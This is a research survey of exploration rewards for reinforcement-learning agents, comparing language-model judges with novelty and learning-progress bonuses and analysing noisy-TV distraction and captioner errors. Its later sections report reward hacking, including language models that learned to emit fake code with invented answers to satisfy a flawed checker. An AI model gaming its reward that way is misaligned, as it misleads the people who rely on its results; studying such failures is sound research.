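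The obvious weakness of a pure judge is that it rewards repetition. An agent that can produce an approved caption at will, for instance by opening and closing a door, earns the full score every time. How well h prevents this depends on how quickly it falls as the count N grows. If an event has a score of 1 and is repeated a thousand times in an episode, the agent earns 1,000 when h is always 1, about 62 when h is 1/√N, about 7.5 when h is 1/N, and about 1.6 when h is 1/N². The count also depends on the exact wording of the caption. In Motif, picking up two gold pieces and picking up four produce different messages, so each has its own count.

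Klissarov and colleagues added their discount partly to stop the agent from fixating on objects it lacks the actions or skills to use. Du and colleagues found it essential to drop goals that the agent had already reached in the episode. The two systems that did most to establish the common-sense view therefore both include a simple novelty measure, so their success is not evidence that a language-model judge is enough by itself.

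Detachment depends mostly on whether h resets. A pure judge or an episodic count rewards the agent for the same route again in the next episode. But a judge gives this reward only at points on the route with captions it rates highly. Most NetHack screens show no message, so long stretches of a route may earn nothing even the first time. A pure judge also gives the same reward for a door in a fully explored maze as for one that leads somewhere new. In the two-maze example, the agent would have a reason to cross the western maze again, but an equally good reason to keep walking round the eastern one.

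A reward based on counts over the whole of training inevitably suffers from exhaustion, because it fades as events are repeated. A reward based only on the judge's score doesn't fade, but it can stop encouraging anything new. Suppose the judge approves of 30 events that the agent can bring about, and rewards each one once per episode. Once the agent achieves all 30 in every episode, it earns the maximum reward and has no incentive to look for useful events that the judge doesn't recognise. Multiplying the judge's score by a novelty bonus based on whole-training counts would push the agent to keep exploring, but it would also bring back detachment and the original form of exhaustion.

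### The displacement view

If c leaves out a lever on the wall, the judge can't value the lever and a count of captions can't register it as new. If J overrates an event, the agent learns to bring it about. Even a low error rate can do a lot of damage, because an agent in training seeks out the captions with the highest rewards, and some of those rewards are the judge's mistakes.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that such mistakes can cancel the benefit of a judge. They used vision-language models to score how closely agents' behaviour matched written instructions, and rewarded the agents accordingly in Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and a long navigation task in a grid world. These agents often did worse than agents with only a novelty bonus. The models gave high scores even when the researchers had reversed a recording of the agent's behaviour,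 cut it short or added "do not" to the instruction.

Huang and colleagues also argue that false positive rewards do more harm than missed ones. An agent that gets no credit for a success is roughly where it would have been without a judge. A false positive reward makes a state look closer to the goal than it is, and the agent must go back and complete the step it skipped. In their mathematical analysis, false positives raise the upper limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, while missed rewards leave that limit unchanged.

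Huang and colleagues also report that ELLM did no better than novelty-driven agents in the original Crafter. False positives may not be the only reason. The original game has far fewer nonsensical actions than Du and colleagues' version, so there is less for common sense to rule out. The judges that Huang and colleagues tested were also crude, since they measured the similarity between lists of numbers without any reasoning. Their results are strong evidence against that kind of judge, but weaker evidence against a language model that compares two events.

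Even with better captions and fewer errors, a language-model judge could still be wrong about what is interesting to a particular learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that this depends on what the learner already knows. In the formula, J depends only on the caption, which is the same for a beginner and an expert. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that language-model judges have worked in practice. But such a judge in effect selects what a person would want to learn next, and a program with a different design and different knowledge may learn more from something else. They add that language models have no special insight into what they themselves are about to understand, and that it is unclear how well they can tell promising directions from dead ends where human intuition doesn't help.

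Recent evidence suggests that language models don't reliably choose goals the way people do either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player chooses one of six potions, guesses its recipe and learns whether the guess was right. After 144 rounds of free play, the player takes a surprise test on all six. People gradually worked their way through the potions, and guessed right 40 percent of the time during free play and 64 percent of the time on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during free play, but their accuracy fell sharply on the test because they had tended to stick with recipes they already knew.

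Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with near-perfect test scores. Step-by-step reasoning somewhat reduced the drop in the other two models, though Molinaro and colleagues found that GPT-5's choice of goals changed little. The models chose their own goals rather than judging another agent's states, so the result applies to reward design only indirectly. But if a judge had the same preference for easy, familiar successes, an agent that followed it would repeat itself.

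Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), who support using language-model judges, warn in *OMNI* that flaws will appear in any model of what is interesting once a system optimises against it. They suggest correcting the model with human feedback as often as necessary.

### Why a judge and a novelty measure might need each other

The combination view assumes that the two kinds of reward fail in different situations. Static on a screen is new but worthless, so h is high and J is low. A trick that the agent has performed a hundred times is valuable but no longer new, so J is high and h is low. Their product is small in both cases. An event can mislead the agent only if it looks both new and worthwhile, as the scenes from films do.

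This argument works for multiplication but not for addition. If the reward is J + h, a high value of either term is enough, so the agent can still keep getting reward from the static or the trick. The result then depends heavily on how the designers weight the two terms.

Combining J and h also helps less when both read the same caption, as in Motif, because neither can respond to something the caption leaves out. A novelty measure that uses the agent's own observations could still draw the agent to the lever that the captioner missed.

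A judge and the agent's record also provide information at different times. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to learning progress and similar measures because they show what the agent has learned only after it has spent the effort. A judge can make an assessment before the agent tries anything, and the agent's record can later show whether that assessment was right for this particular agent.

Their own theory gives a reason to take the record seriously. They treat learning as a search for ever shorter descriptions of the data, and a breakthrough as a sudden drop in the length of the shortest description found so far. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments with three very simple kinds of computer program showed the same pattern. Recent progress is therefore a sign of more to come, at least in this idealised setting.

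### OMNI: learning progress filtered by interest

OMNI, the system by Zhang and colleagues, applies this combination to tasks instead of states. The agent earns a reward for completing the task it is given, such as collecting wood. The language model helps choose which task the agent should practise next, but doesn't set the reward.

The system regularly tests the agent and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task. The average p_recent follows the latest tests, while p_gradual is a smoothed copy that lags behind. The chance that OMNI picks a task is proportional to

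w × m

where w grows with the gap |p_recent − p_gradual|, and m is 1 if the language model finds the task interesting and 0.001 if it finds it boring. A wide gap means that the agent's success rate is changing. The sign of the change doesn't matter, so a task that the agent has begun to forget also comes back into practice. Before computing the gap, the system rescales the averages so that changes at low success rates count for more.

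The prompt describes the environment, gives examples of interesting choices and lists the tasks that the agent already does well. The model then predicts which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting to learn next. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 for Crafter and GPT-4 for BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions.

The Crafter test left out the survival part of the game and mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with two kinds of distraction. Ninety were boring variations in number, such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood. Another 1,023 were so hard that the agent always failed. Learning progress alone screens out the hard tasks, because a success rate stuck at zero shows no progress, but it doesn't screen out the boring ones. If all 105 feasible tasks showed equal progress, the agent would spend 86 percent of its practice on boring tasks. With the factor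 m and a judge that sorted every task correctly, that share would fall to 0.6 percent.

A third environment, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 invented tasks during training and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned when the agent succeeds at least 20 percent of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or more than 60 percent in the kitchen.

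| Measure | Random choice of task | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: worthwhile tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: worthwhile and boring tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success on worthwhile tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks than the agent guided by learning progress alone, although it rarely practised them. Collecting wood once teaches most of what an agent needs to collect it five times. The language model was almost as useful as a hand-written rule that labelled the tasks correctly, and it still helped when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of other tasks.

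These are large improvements over learning progress, but they support only half of the combination view. The experiment shows that judgment improves a progress measure, but it doesn't show whether a judge needs one, because no agent in the main comparison used the judge without learning progress. The designers also decided what counted as boring, and the prompt came close to describing the answer by asking for "interestingly different" skills. In the kitchen, the learning-progress agent had to choose among randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, and each method was tested only on tasks it had sampled itself. Much of the gap there probably comes from GPT-4's ability to invent feasible tasks.

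OMNI doesn't fit the formula exactly, because its judge sees a list of what the agent can do. Its J therefore depends on history as well as on the caption, which partly answers the objection that a judge can't tell a beginner from an expert. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) goes further. It asks a language model whether each newly generated task is different enough from the most similar tasks in an archive of earlier ones to be interesting.

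Later work has also improved how progress is measured. Testing an agent on every task is impractical when there are many tasks. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language-model agent to estimate its own past and current ability on each goal. Practice on one goal also changes the estimates for goals with similar meanings. The agent picks goals in proportion to the estimated change in its ability.

### SENSEI: switching between interest and uncertainty

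SENSEI, the image-based system by Sancaktar and colleagues, combines the two kinds of reward at every step the agent takes. The interest score comes from the reward model trained on GPT-4's choices between images, with 100,000 pairs for each MiniHack task and 200,000 for Robodesk, a simulated desk. Each comparison cost less than half a cent. Sancaktar and colleagues had to measure novelty differently because there were no captions to count.

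The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from its actions. The world model also learns to predict the interest score, which lets the agent evaluate situations that it has only imagined. The novelty bonus is the disagreement that Plan2Explore uses, here among eight networks that predict the next state of the world model:

disagreement = (1/D) × (Var₁ + Var₂ + … + Var_D)

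D is the number of values that describe the state, and each Var is the variance of the eight predictions for one of those values. On pure static, the networks should all learn to predict the same average, so the bonus should fade even though the static remains unpredictable.

The two rewards are added, with weights α and β that depend on the situation:

reward = α × interest + β × disagreement

In the MiniHack task with a key and a locked door, α is 1 and β is 0.1 while the predicted interest is below its 90th percentile. Once interest reaches that level, α falls to 0.3 and β rises to 1, which makes disagreement about 33 times as important relative to interest. The agent therefore heads for something interesting first, such as the key, and then tries actions with uncertain results, such as picking it up. In Robodesk, β is zero until the agent reaches an interesting state.

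Sancaktar and colleagues took the idea from Go-Explore, although SENSEI keeps no record of places to return to. The switch makes the sum behave more like a product, because the agent earns the full bonus for uncertainty only where interest is already high. The percentile is a moving average, so as the agent gets better at finding interesting states, it needs a higher score to trigger the switch.

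In the MiniHack experiment described earlier, where each agent explored for 500,000 steps, SENSEI's agent solved both tasks more often than agents with disagreement alone or interest alone. When agents later learned the tasks, those that started from SENSEI's world model learned fastest in both. Those that started from Plan2Explore's world model didn't consistently beat those that started from nothing, because the experience gathered through unguided curiosity was of limited use.

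The Robodesk experiment lasted a million steps but had only three runs, so differences on single objects could be due to chance. SENSEI's agent handled most objects more often than Plan2Explore or RND did, and it also completed most of the benchmark's tasks more often. One exception was moving the sliding cabinet all the way, which Plan2Explore achieved often simply by stretching out the robot's arm. The agent touched objects even more often with a hand-written judge than with GPT-4, which Sancaktar and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's choices.

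They also tried six pairs of fixed weights in Robodesk. None consistently matched the version with the switch, so adding a judge to a novelty bonus evidently isn't enough. With a high weight on interest, the agent mostly stayed with the drawer, the buttons and one of the blocks. With the switch, all four settings they tried did at least as well as Plan2Explore.

SENSEI is better evidence for the combination view than OMNI because it beat each of its two components used alone, though it was tested only in two small dungeons and one desk environment. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a little support from a grid world with a key and a door. Its agents learned faster with the sum of a language-model reward and a novelty reward than with the novelty reward alone. But each setup was run only three times, and one of the combined runs went noticeably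 worse than the other two.

### Questions that evidence can answer

The three views lead to different expectations about experiments that researchers can run:

- How much does an agent with a judge slow down when its world contains random events? If the common-sense view is right, the slowdown should be small. If the displacement view is right, it should grow when the events produce new captions that the judge sometimes likes.
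- What happens when the captions are wrong or leave things out? A gradual decline would suggest that judges tolerate ordinary errors. If the agent instead learns to seek out the errors, even a few could ruin its training.
- Does an agent repeat itself when the designers remove h and keep the judge? If it does, a further test is whether a more capable judge solves the problem or whether some form of novelty measure is always necessary.
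- Do agents with a judge go back to half-explored places without a memory of where those places are? The common-sense view implies that they should. A judge that likes all doors equally gives them no reason to prefer the unexplored ones.
- Does an agent keep improving after it has mastered everything the judge approves of, and if it stops, does a novelty bonus or a fresh round of judging get it going again?
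- As training continues, do the judge's reward and success at the task rise together? If the reward keeps rising while success stalls or falls, the agent has found a way to please the judge without doing what the designers wanted.

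## Random events and the noisy-TV problem

How well a judge protects an agent from randomness depends on what the random source shows. Static is easy to handle because an accurate captioner describes every frame the same way. Constantly changing scenes, such as films on a television, are harder because even accurate captions differ from one scene to the next. Wrong captions cause further problems.

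### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the noisy-TV problem when they trained curious agents on games in 2018, so they built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. It could move forwards, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing, and it earned a task reward of 1 only when it reached the goal. The agent never reached the goal with the task reward alone, but it usually learned to reach it every time when a prediction-error bonus was added.

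Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. They tried one bonus that measured prediction errors on the features Pathak and colleagues had designed, and another that measured them on the output of a random network. The television drastically slowed learning with both, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran for long enough.

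The bonus for the television doesn't fade because random events keep producing prediction error. Suppose a lamp comes on at random half the time, with on coded as 1 and off as 0. The best a model can do is always predict ½, which gives a squared error of ¼ every time, however long the agent watches.

The same thing can happen without a television. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge using BYOL-Explore, a strong curiosity method that predicts an encoded version of the next frame. They used "sticky actions", a standard way of adding randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. BYOL-Explore explored the ordinary game well, but with sticky actions and no task reward it stopped making progress almost immediately.

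### Why random network distillation is only a partial repair

Burda and colleagues gave RND a fixed target so that randomness would no longer add to the error. But every frame of static is still new to the predictor, so its error falls only if it learns to imitate the fixed network on static in general. Jarrett and colleagues point out that it may never do this well when the noise is diffuse enough. The agent then still gets stuck, now because each new frame of static looks like a new place.

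Jarrett and colleagues tested this in a small maze where the agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it and earns no task reward. They measured progress by how many of four markers the agent reached, and ran each method three times. Without noise, RND and BYOL-Explore both reached all four. When obstacles moved back and forth at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the second marker, while RND still explored the whole maze. RND did worse when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames. When the agent could trigger the pixels by doing nothing, BYOL-Explore got stuck immediately, and even RND did much worse.

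Jarrett and colleagues introduced BYOL-Hindsight, a method that explored as well with the on-demand pixel noise as without it. They explain the idea with a bet on a die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five, which fully explains it. BYOL-Hindsight gives its predictor a learned summary of the random part of each outcome and rewards the agent only for what remains unexplained.

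In *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2023), an agent searching a 3D maze for a red box carried the television with it, so it could watch fresh static at any moment. An agent with no bonus averaged a task reward of about 0.85. RND did worse, and so did a bonus for disagreement among several models, the kind of novelty measure that SENSEI combines with its judge. Le and colleagues raised RND's score to about 0.9 by adding a memory of past prediction errors and rewarding only unfamiliar kinds of error. The gain over no bonus is small, but the maze was evidently easy enough to solve without curiosity, so a bonus could do little more than avoid causing harm.

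### Paying for progress instead of error

Claims about language-model judges need a comparison with current curiosity rewards that don't use language. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces rewarding learning progress to Schmidhuber in 1991. Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), introduced by Hou and colleagues in 2025, is a recent version of this approach and a demanding standard for judges.

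LPM uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. An error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the difference:

bonus = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

Suppose the agent pushes a door, and updating the model reduces its error in predicting what happens from 0.4 to 0.2. The bonus is log 0.4 − log 0.2, or about 0.69. For static, the error might be 1.0 both before and after the update, so the bonus is zero. The agent also earns nothing for a corridor that the model already predicts perfectly.

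Keeping the old dynamics model and comparing the two errors directly would be simpler, but Hou and colleagues show that the difference can be negative even when the model has learned something. They show that the average that the error model estimates avoids this problem. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the model learned nothing from the latest data.

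The simplest test of LPM used images of handwritten digits. A picture of a zero was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a one was followed by a random digit from two to nine. LPM's bonus for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, which estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to reach zero and favoured the random digits until then. A third method, EDT, which rewards distance from earlier states in the episode, favoured them throughout.

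Hou and colleagues then ran each method ten times on pure exploration in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In the calm version, EDT visited the most places, 1,276, and LPM was close behind. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, LPM led with 1,434. It also led, with 1,340, in the version where the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood still. Averaged over the three versions, LPM led the next-best method by 7.6 percent.

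The differences were larger in MountainCar, a small driving task. Here the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows what percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| What earns the bonus | Without noise | With noise on demand | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
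| Disagreement among models | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
| Distance from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 | 35% |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 39% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |
| Prediction error on Pathak's features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

LPM lost the least, but it did not explore best without noise. Its results with noise varied so much between runs that its six-point lead over disagreement could be due to chance. On Atari games with a similar source of random photographs, its score fell by 3.9 percent in Space Invaders and 4.7 percent in UpNDown, and barely changed in Ms Pac-Man.

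LPM still rewards an agent for learning things that aren't worth learning. If a television plays the same hundred advertisements in a fixed order, the agent can learn the sequence, so it earns a bonus until it has memorised them all. A judge could withhold that bonus from the start. The judge therefore needs to handle noise as well as LPM does and also avoid rewarding useless learning.

### Measuring novelty on descriptions

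In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2022) kept the novelty bonus but applied it to language instead of pixels. They note that a person would probably describe the static as "a TV with no signal" whatever the pattern of dots. An agent that looks for new descriptions should therefore soon leave the television.

Tam and colleagues didn't test the television thought experiment, but they did test whether descriptions are a better basis for novelty than pictures, in a simulated house and a simulated city. A program with access to the simulator's internal data wrote the captions, which were used only to calculate the agent's bonus and never shown to the agent. In the house, an agent with RND on captions learned to lift objects 33 percent faster than one with RND on pictures. On the harder task of putting an object on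 a bed or a tray, the agent with captions had mastered the task by the time the agent with pictures was beginning to learn.

Captions might help merely because there are fewer of them than pictures. To check, Tam and colleagues trained a network to caption the agent's view and used its error as the bonus. They compared this with a version in which a fixed random rule assigned the same captions, in the same proportions, to groups of pictures that had little to do with the captions' meaning. The scrambled captions helped on the lifting task, but the agent failed to learn to put objects in place or to find a particular toy. So the benefit depends on which pictures share a caption, as well as on how many captions there are.

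The agent's only task in the city was to explore. The novelty bonus compared each new state with earlier states in the same episode, and Tam and colleagues varied what it compared. The table gives the average number of map squares visited, out of 1,024, some of which the agent could not reach.

| What the novelty bonus compares | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| Visual features that the agent can influence | 83 |
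| Pictures, encoded by an image classifier | 111 |
| Pictures, encoded by models trained on captioned photographs | 153–162 |
| Captions | 225–241 |
| The agent's exact coordinates | 346 |

The fourth row matters for worlds that supply no text. Models trained to match photographs with captions bring some of the benefit of language to pictures, so an agent using them covered almost twice as much ground as with the usual visual features, without a captioner. Tam and colleagues also mention a study from the same year in which Mu and colleagues found that hand-written descriptions improved exploration in a two-dimensional grid world.

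Describing observations in words removes only the noise that doesn't change the description. For example, the captioner in the simulated house lists the objects in view. If a screen there showed four objects at each step, drawn at random from 30, there would be 27,405 possible sets, and an agent that watched for a whole 600-step episode would see only a handful of repeats. Nearly every step would produce a new and accurate caption. Comparing captions by meaning would help a little, because lists that share three objects would count as similar, but the agent would still get more reward there than in a quiet room.

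LPM would give no reward for this screen once its model had learned that the next set is unpredictable. A novelty bonus on captions handles this kind of randomness less well than a good measure of learning progress on raw observations.

### A screen with a thousand captions

Adding a language-model judge reduces the reward an agent gets for watching a noisy TV, but the reward can be large even with a strict judge and a strong safeguard against repetition.

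Suppose a screen shows one of 1,000 equally likely captions at each step. The judge gives 50 of them a score of 1 and the rest 0. To discourage repetition, the nth time a caption appears in an episode, its reward is its score divided by n³. This is Motif's discount with β set to 3.

An agent watches for 200 steps. Let N be the number of times that one particular caption appears. The expected reward is

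50 × [P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2)/2³ + P(N ≥ 3)/3³ + …]

The chance that a given caption appears at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.181. The chance that it appears at least twice is only about 0.017, and the reward for a second appearance is an eighth. The bracket is about 0.184, and the total is about 9.2.

By comparison, the judge also scores opening a door at 1, and an agent that opens the same door 200 times earns 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 and so on, for a total of about 1.2. The table shows some other cases.

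| What the agent does for 200 steps | Reward without the discount | Reward with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Opens one door again and again | 200 | 1.2 |
| Watches the screen; the judge approves all 1,000 captions | 200 | 184 |
| Watches the screen; the judge approves 50 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Watches the screen; the judge approves none | 0 | 0 |

The discount removes more than 99 percent of the reward for the door but only about 8 percent of the reward for the screen, because it reduces the reward for repeated events and the screen rarely repeats. The judge has a larger effect on the screen, cutting the reward for watching it to a twentieth, but the remaining 9.2 is still a lot. To earn as much by exploring, the agent would have to find a new approved event about every 22 steps, which it may not be able to do early in training.

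In a very long episode, the 1,000 captions would eventually run out, so the agent could earn at most 50 × 1.2, or about 60, before the count resets. But if the screen never repeated a sentence and the judge still approved one in twenty, the agent would earn about 10 every 200 steps indefinitely. This would recreate the noisy-TV problem with interesting sentences instead of unpredictable pixels.

Keeping the count over all of training would permanently cap the total reward for the 1,000 captions at 60. It would also bring back detachment and exhaustion, and it would not limit the reward from a screen that keeps showing new sentences.

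A judge that approves none of the captions solves the problem completely, so success depends mainly on whether it can distinguish events on a screen from real events in the game. "A chest of gold opens" and "a screen shows a chest of gold opening" can both be accurate captions of the same moment. A language model that takes the whole second caption into account could reasonably score it at zero, but a judge that responds mainly to promising words would reward both captions for the gold. The simplified version of ELLM that Zheng and colleagues built is a judge of this second type, yet it did well on their main NetHack tasks. Good results in an ordinary game therefore don't guarantee that a judge would reject captions of events on a screen.

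A 5 percent approval rate isn't especially pessimistic either. Motif sets only the lower half of its scores to zero, so a screen that replayed typical game messages might earn a reward for many of them.

Multiplying the judge's score by a measure of learning progress should work better than multiplying it by a count. The screen's next caption stays unpredictable, so learning progress soon falls to zero, and so does the product, even if the judge scores the captions highly. The agent would still be rewarded for doors and keys while it was learning about them, but that reward would also end once it had mastered them.

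### GLANCE and the return of prediction error

Some recent agents are vision-language models, and one way to make them explore returns to rewarding prediction error. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced this method, GLANCE, for a model with three billion parameters in *What You Think is What You See*. At each turn, the model writes down what it sees, its reasoning, what it predicts it will see next and the action it chooses. GLANCE rewards the model when the next image differs from its prediction.

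The comparison needs text and images in a common form. A small network, the projector, converts the model's internal representation of its written prediction into a list of numbers ŷ. A slowly updated copy of the model's vision encoder turns the actual next image into a list y. The bonus is

bonus = β ‖ŷ/‖ŷ‖ − y/‖y‖‖²

where β is 0.1 on most tasks and 0.3 for navigation. No judge decides whether the next image matters, so this is a prediction-error bonus, even though the prediction starts out as a sentence.

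The GLANCE bonus improved results on most tasks. The table compares the success rates of agents with and without the bonus. All the agents earned a sparse task reward and a small reward for writing in the right format.

| Task | Without GLANCE | With GLANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| FrozenLake (crossing ice with holes) | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Finding objects in a 3D home | 0.79 | 0.81 |
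| Handling objects with a robot arm | 0.91 | 0.94 |

None of these experiments included a noisy screen. In FrozenLake, the player normally slips sideways on the ice at random, but Li and colleagues turned slipping off. Episodes also lasted only three or four turns, which left the agent little time to be distracted.

The formula suggests that GLANCE has the noisy-TV problem, though perhaps not with static. After scaling, both lists have length 1. If the next image is random, the best the projector can do is to point towards the average of the possible scaled encodings, and the error that remains is, on average,

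2 − 2‖m‖

where m is that average. If the vision encoder gives all frames of static nearly the same encoding, ‖m‖ is close to 1 and the error is close to zero. The encoder then does the same job as the caption "a TV with no signal". But suppose the screen shows one of 100 equally likely pictures whose encodings are all at right angles to one another. Then ‖m‖ is 0.1, and the error stays at 1.8 however long the agent trains. Real encodings would be less spread out, but the error would still not disappear.

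GLANCE is probably vulnerable to noise on demand, although it also trains its vision encoder, which might learn to leave out what it can't predict. BYOL-Explore has a similar design, comparing its predictions with the output of a slowly updated encoder that it trains along the way, and noise on demand immediately trapped it in the maze that Jarrett and colleagues used. These experiments didn't test GLANCE.

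Its reset rule could make matters worse. Li and colleagues found that the projector learns so quickly that the bonus disappears early, which they call curiosity drain. To counter this, they reset the projector to random values whenever the prediction error has changed by less than 0.1 per step for 20 or 30 steps in a row. In Sokoban, success rates rose after the resets. But the rule depends on how much the error changes, not on how large it is. An agent's error on a random screen may be high but steady on average, which could trigger a reset just as mastery does. The reset can't make the screen predictable, so the agent would relearn everything else, and the screen would be as rewarding as before.

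The fullest version of the system does include a language-model judge, which compares the agent's descriptions and predictions with the true state of the game and rewards correct ones. In Sokoban, the success rate was 0.63 with neither this judge nor the curiosity bonus, 0.67 with the bonus alone, 0.79 with the judge alone and 0.85 with both. On a random screen, the two rewards would conflict, because a wrong prediction raises the curiosity bonus but forfeits the judge's reward. A judge of accuracy might therefore offer some protection from noise, even though it doesn't assess what is interesting.

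### A direct test

The main experiments on ELLM, Motif, ONI and SENSEI don't include a random screen. Motif and ONI did well in NetHack, where chance plays a large part, which suggests that ordinary randomness doesn't severely impair an agent with a judge. But the researchers didn't vary the amount of randomness, so their results don't show how much it hurt performance. The case that judges ignore noise is based on reasoning and on results from related methods.

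A direct test would be fairly cheap. It could use Crafter or a MiniHack task with one extra action, "watch the screen", as in the television experiments. A program with access to the game's internal data should write the captions, so that captioning errors don't affect the result. Each agent would train in five versions of the world:

- The screen is blank.
- The screen shows fresh static with the same caption every time.
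- The screen shows random scenes, and the judge approves none of their captions.
- The screen shows random scenes, and the judge approves about 5 percent of their captions when it reads them as ordinary events.
- The screen shows the same scenes as in the fourth version, but every caption says that they are on a screen.

The comparison should include agents that use a novelty bonus on captions, a judge alone, a judge with an episodic count, LPM, and a judge combined with LPM. It would also be useful to include an agent whose judge approves the same number of captions as the real judge but chooses them at random. If this agent did as well as the one with the real judge, the benefit would come from rewarding fewer events, not from the judge's assessment of them.

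The main measures would be the share of time spent watching the screen and how much task success falls compared with the blank screen. LPM's 12 percent drop in MountainCar is a rough guide to a good result, though the drop should be measured again in the new world. At least ten runs per agent would be sensible because LPM's results varied so much across five runs.

The fourth version would help decide between the common-sense view and the displacement view, since only the displacement view predicts a large loss there. The fifth would show whether the judge can distinguish an event from a picture of one. If it can, its agent should lose no more in this version than it does with static.

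## Errors in the description of the state

The captions on the screen in the last section were accurate. In most environments, a captioner or vision-language model has to infer events from images, and it sometimes makes mistakes. An agent can then earn rewards for events that never happened, even in a deterministic environment. The harm depends on where the mistakes occur and how many there are.

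### Errors that average out and errors that an agent can find

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever a captioner reports that the agent has picked up a key. The captioner reports a real pickup with probability d, and falsely reports one at any other step with probability f. If nothing else affects these chances, a pickup earns d on average and any other step earns f, a difference of d − f. With d at 0.95 and f at 0.02, the difference is 0.93, close to the 1 that a perfect captioner would give. The errors make the reward noisier, so the agent needs more experience to learn from it, but they don't draw the agent to any particular place.

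The one exception is when picking up the key ends the episode. Even evenly spread errors can then teach the agent not to pick it up, because it would lose the false rewards it could collect by carrying on. With a discount γ of 0.99, these are worth up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, about twice the reward for the key.

Suppose all the false reports come from one spot, where the captioner mistakes a yellow lamp for a key. An agent that wanders at random spends 2 percent of its time there, so about 2 percent of the reports are false at first. But the agent can learn to stand under the lamp and earn a reward at every step, and then nearly all the reports are false.

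Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Random errors can depend on whether the learner really succeeded, but not on anything else it did, so their rate stays constant during training. Systematic errors depend on what the learner did, so their rate can change as it learns to trigger or avoid them. The researchers trained language models on sums with decimals, adding one kind of error at a time to a correct checker.

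| Error added to the checker | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false rewards or random missed rewards | Slower learning, similar final level |
| No reward for right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Reward for wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Reward for any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Reward for any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

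The last two rows differ because the models learned different habits with each word. They could write "Certainly" and then do the sum properly, but to use "python" they learned to write something like computer code, followed by an invented result. The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides, which produces more errors, only made accuracy level off.

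Systematic errors don't always have such consequences. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an experiment in which small code-writing models were trained with test suites that wrongly accept certain programs. The errors in each task were permanent, yet the amount of reward for wrong programs stayed flat over 400 training steps, and the models still improved. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training and argues that some help. A systematic error can do damage only if the learner comes across it and can reproduce it.

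These experiments involved language models, but the distinction matters for exploring agents too, because distillation can turn random errors into systematic ones. A language model may give different verdicts on the same caption. ONI-retrieval, the variant of ONI that looks verdicts up in a table, queries the model once per caption and stores the answer, so one random error affects every later occurrence of that caption. A network trained on many comparisons averages out random errors on common captions, but has few comparisons to average for rare ones. Once its training ends, the reward model gives the same input the same score every time, and an agent can learn to seek out the remaining errors.

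### Why most rewards for a rare event can be undeserved

Useful events are rare at the start of training, so false reports can outnumber true ones. Suppose an event occurs in 0.1 percent of steps, and the captioner detects it 95 percent of the time but falsely reports it in 2 percent of other steps. In 100,000 steps, the captioner reports 95 of the 100 real events and 1,998 events that didn't happen. Only 95 of the 2,093 rewards, or about 4.5 percent, are for real events, even though the captioner is right in 98 percent of steps.

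If p is the share of steps in which the event occurs, the general formula is

share of rewards deserved = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Event occurs in | Detected | Falsely reported | Rewards deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of steps | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% of steps | 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
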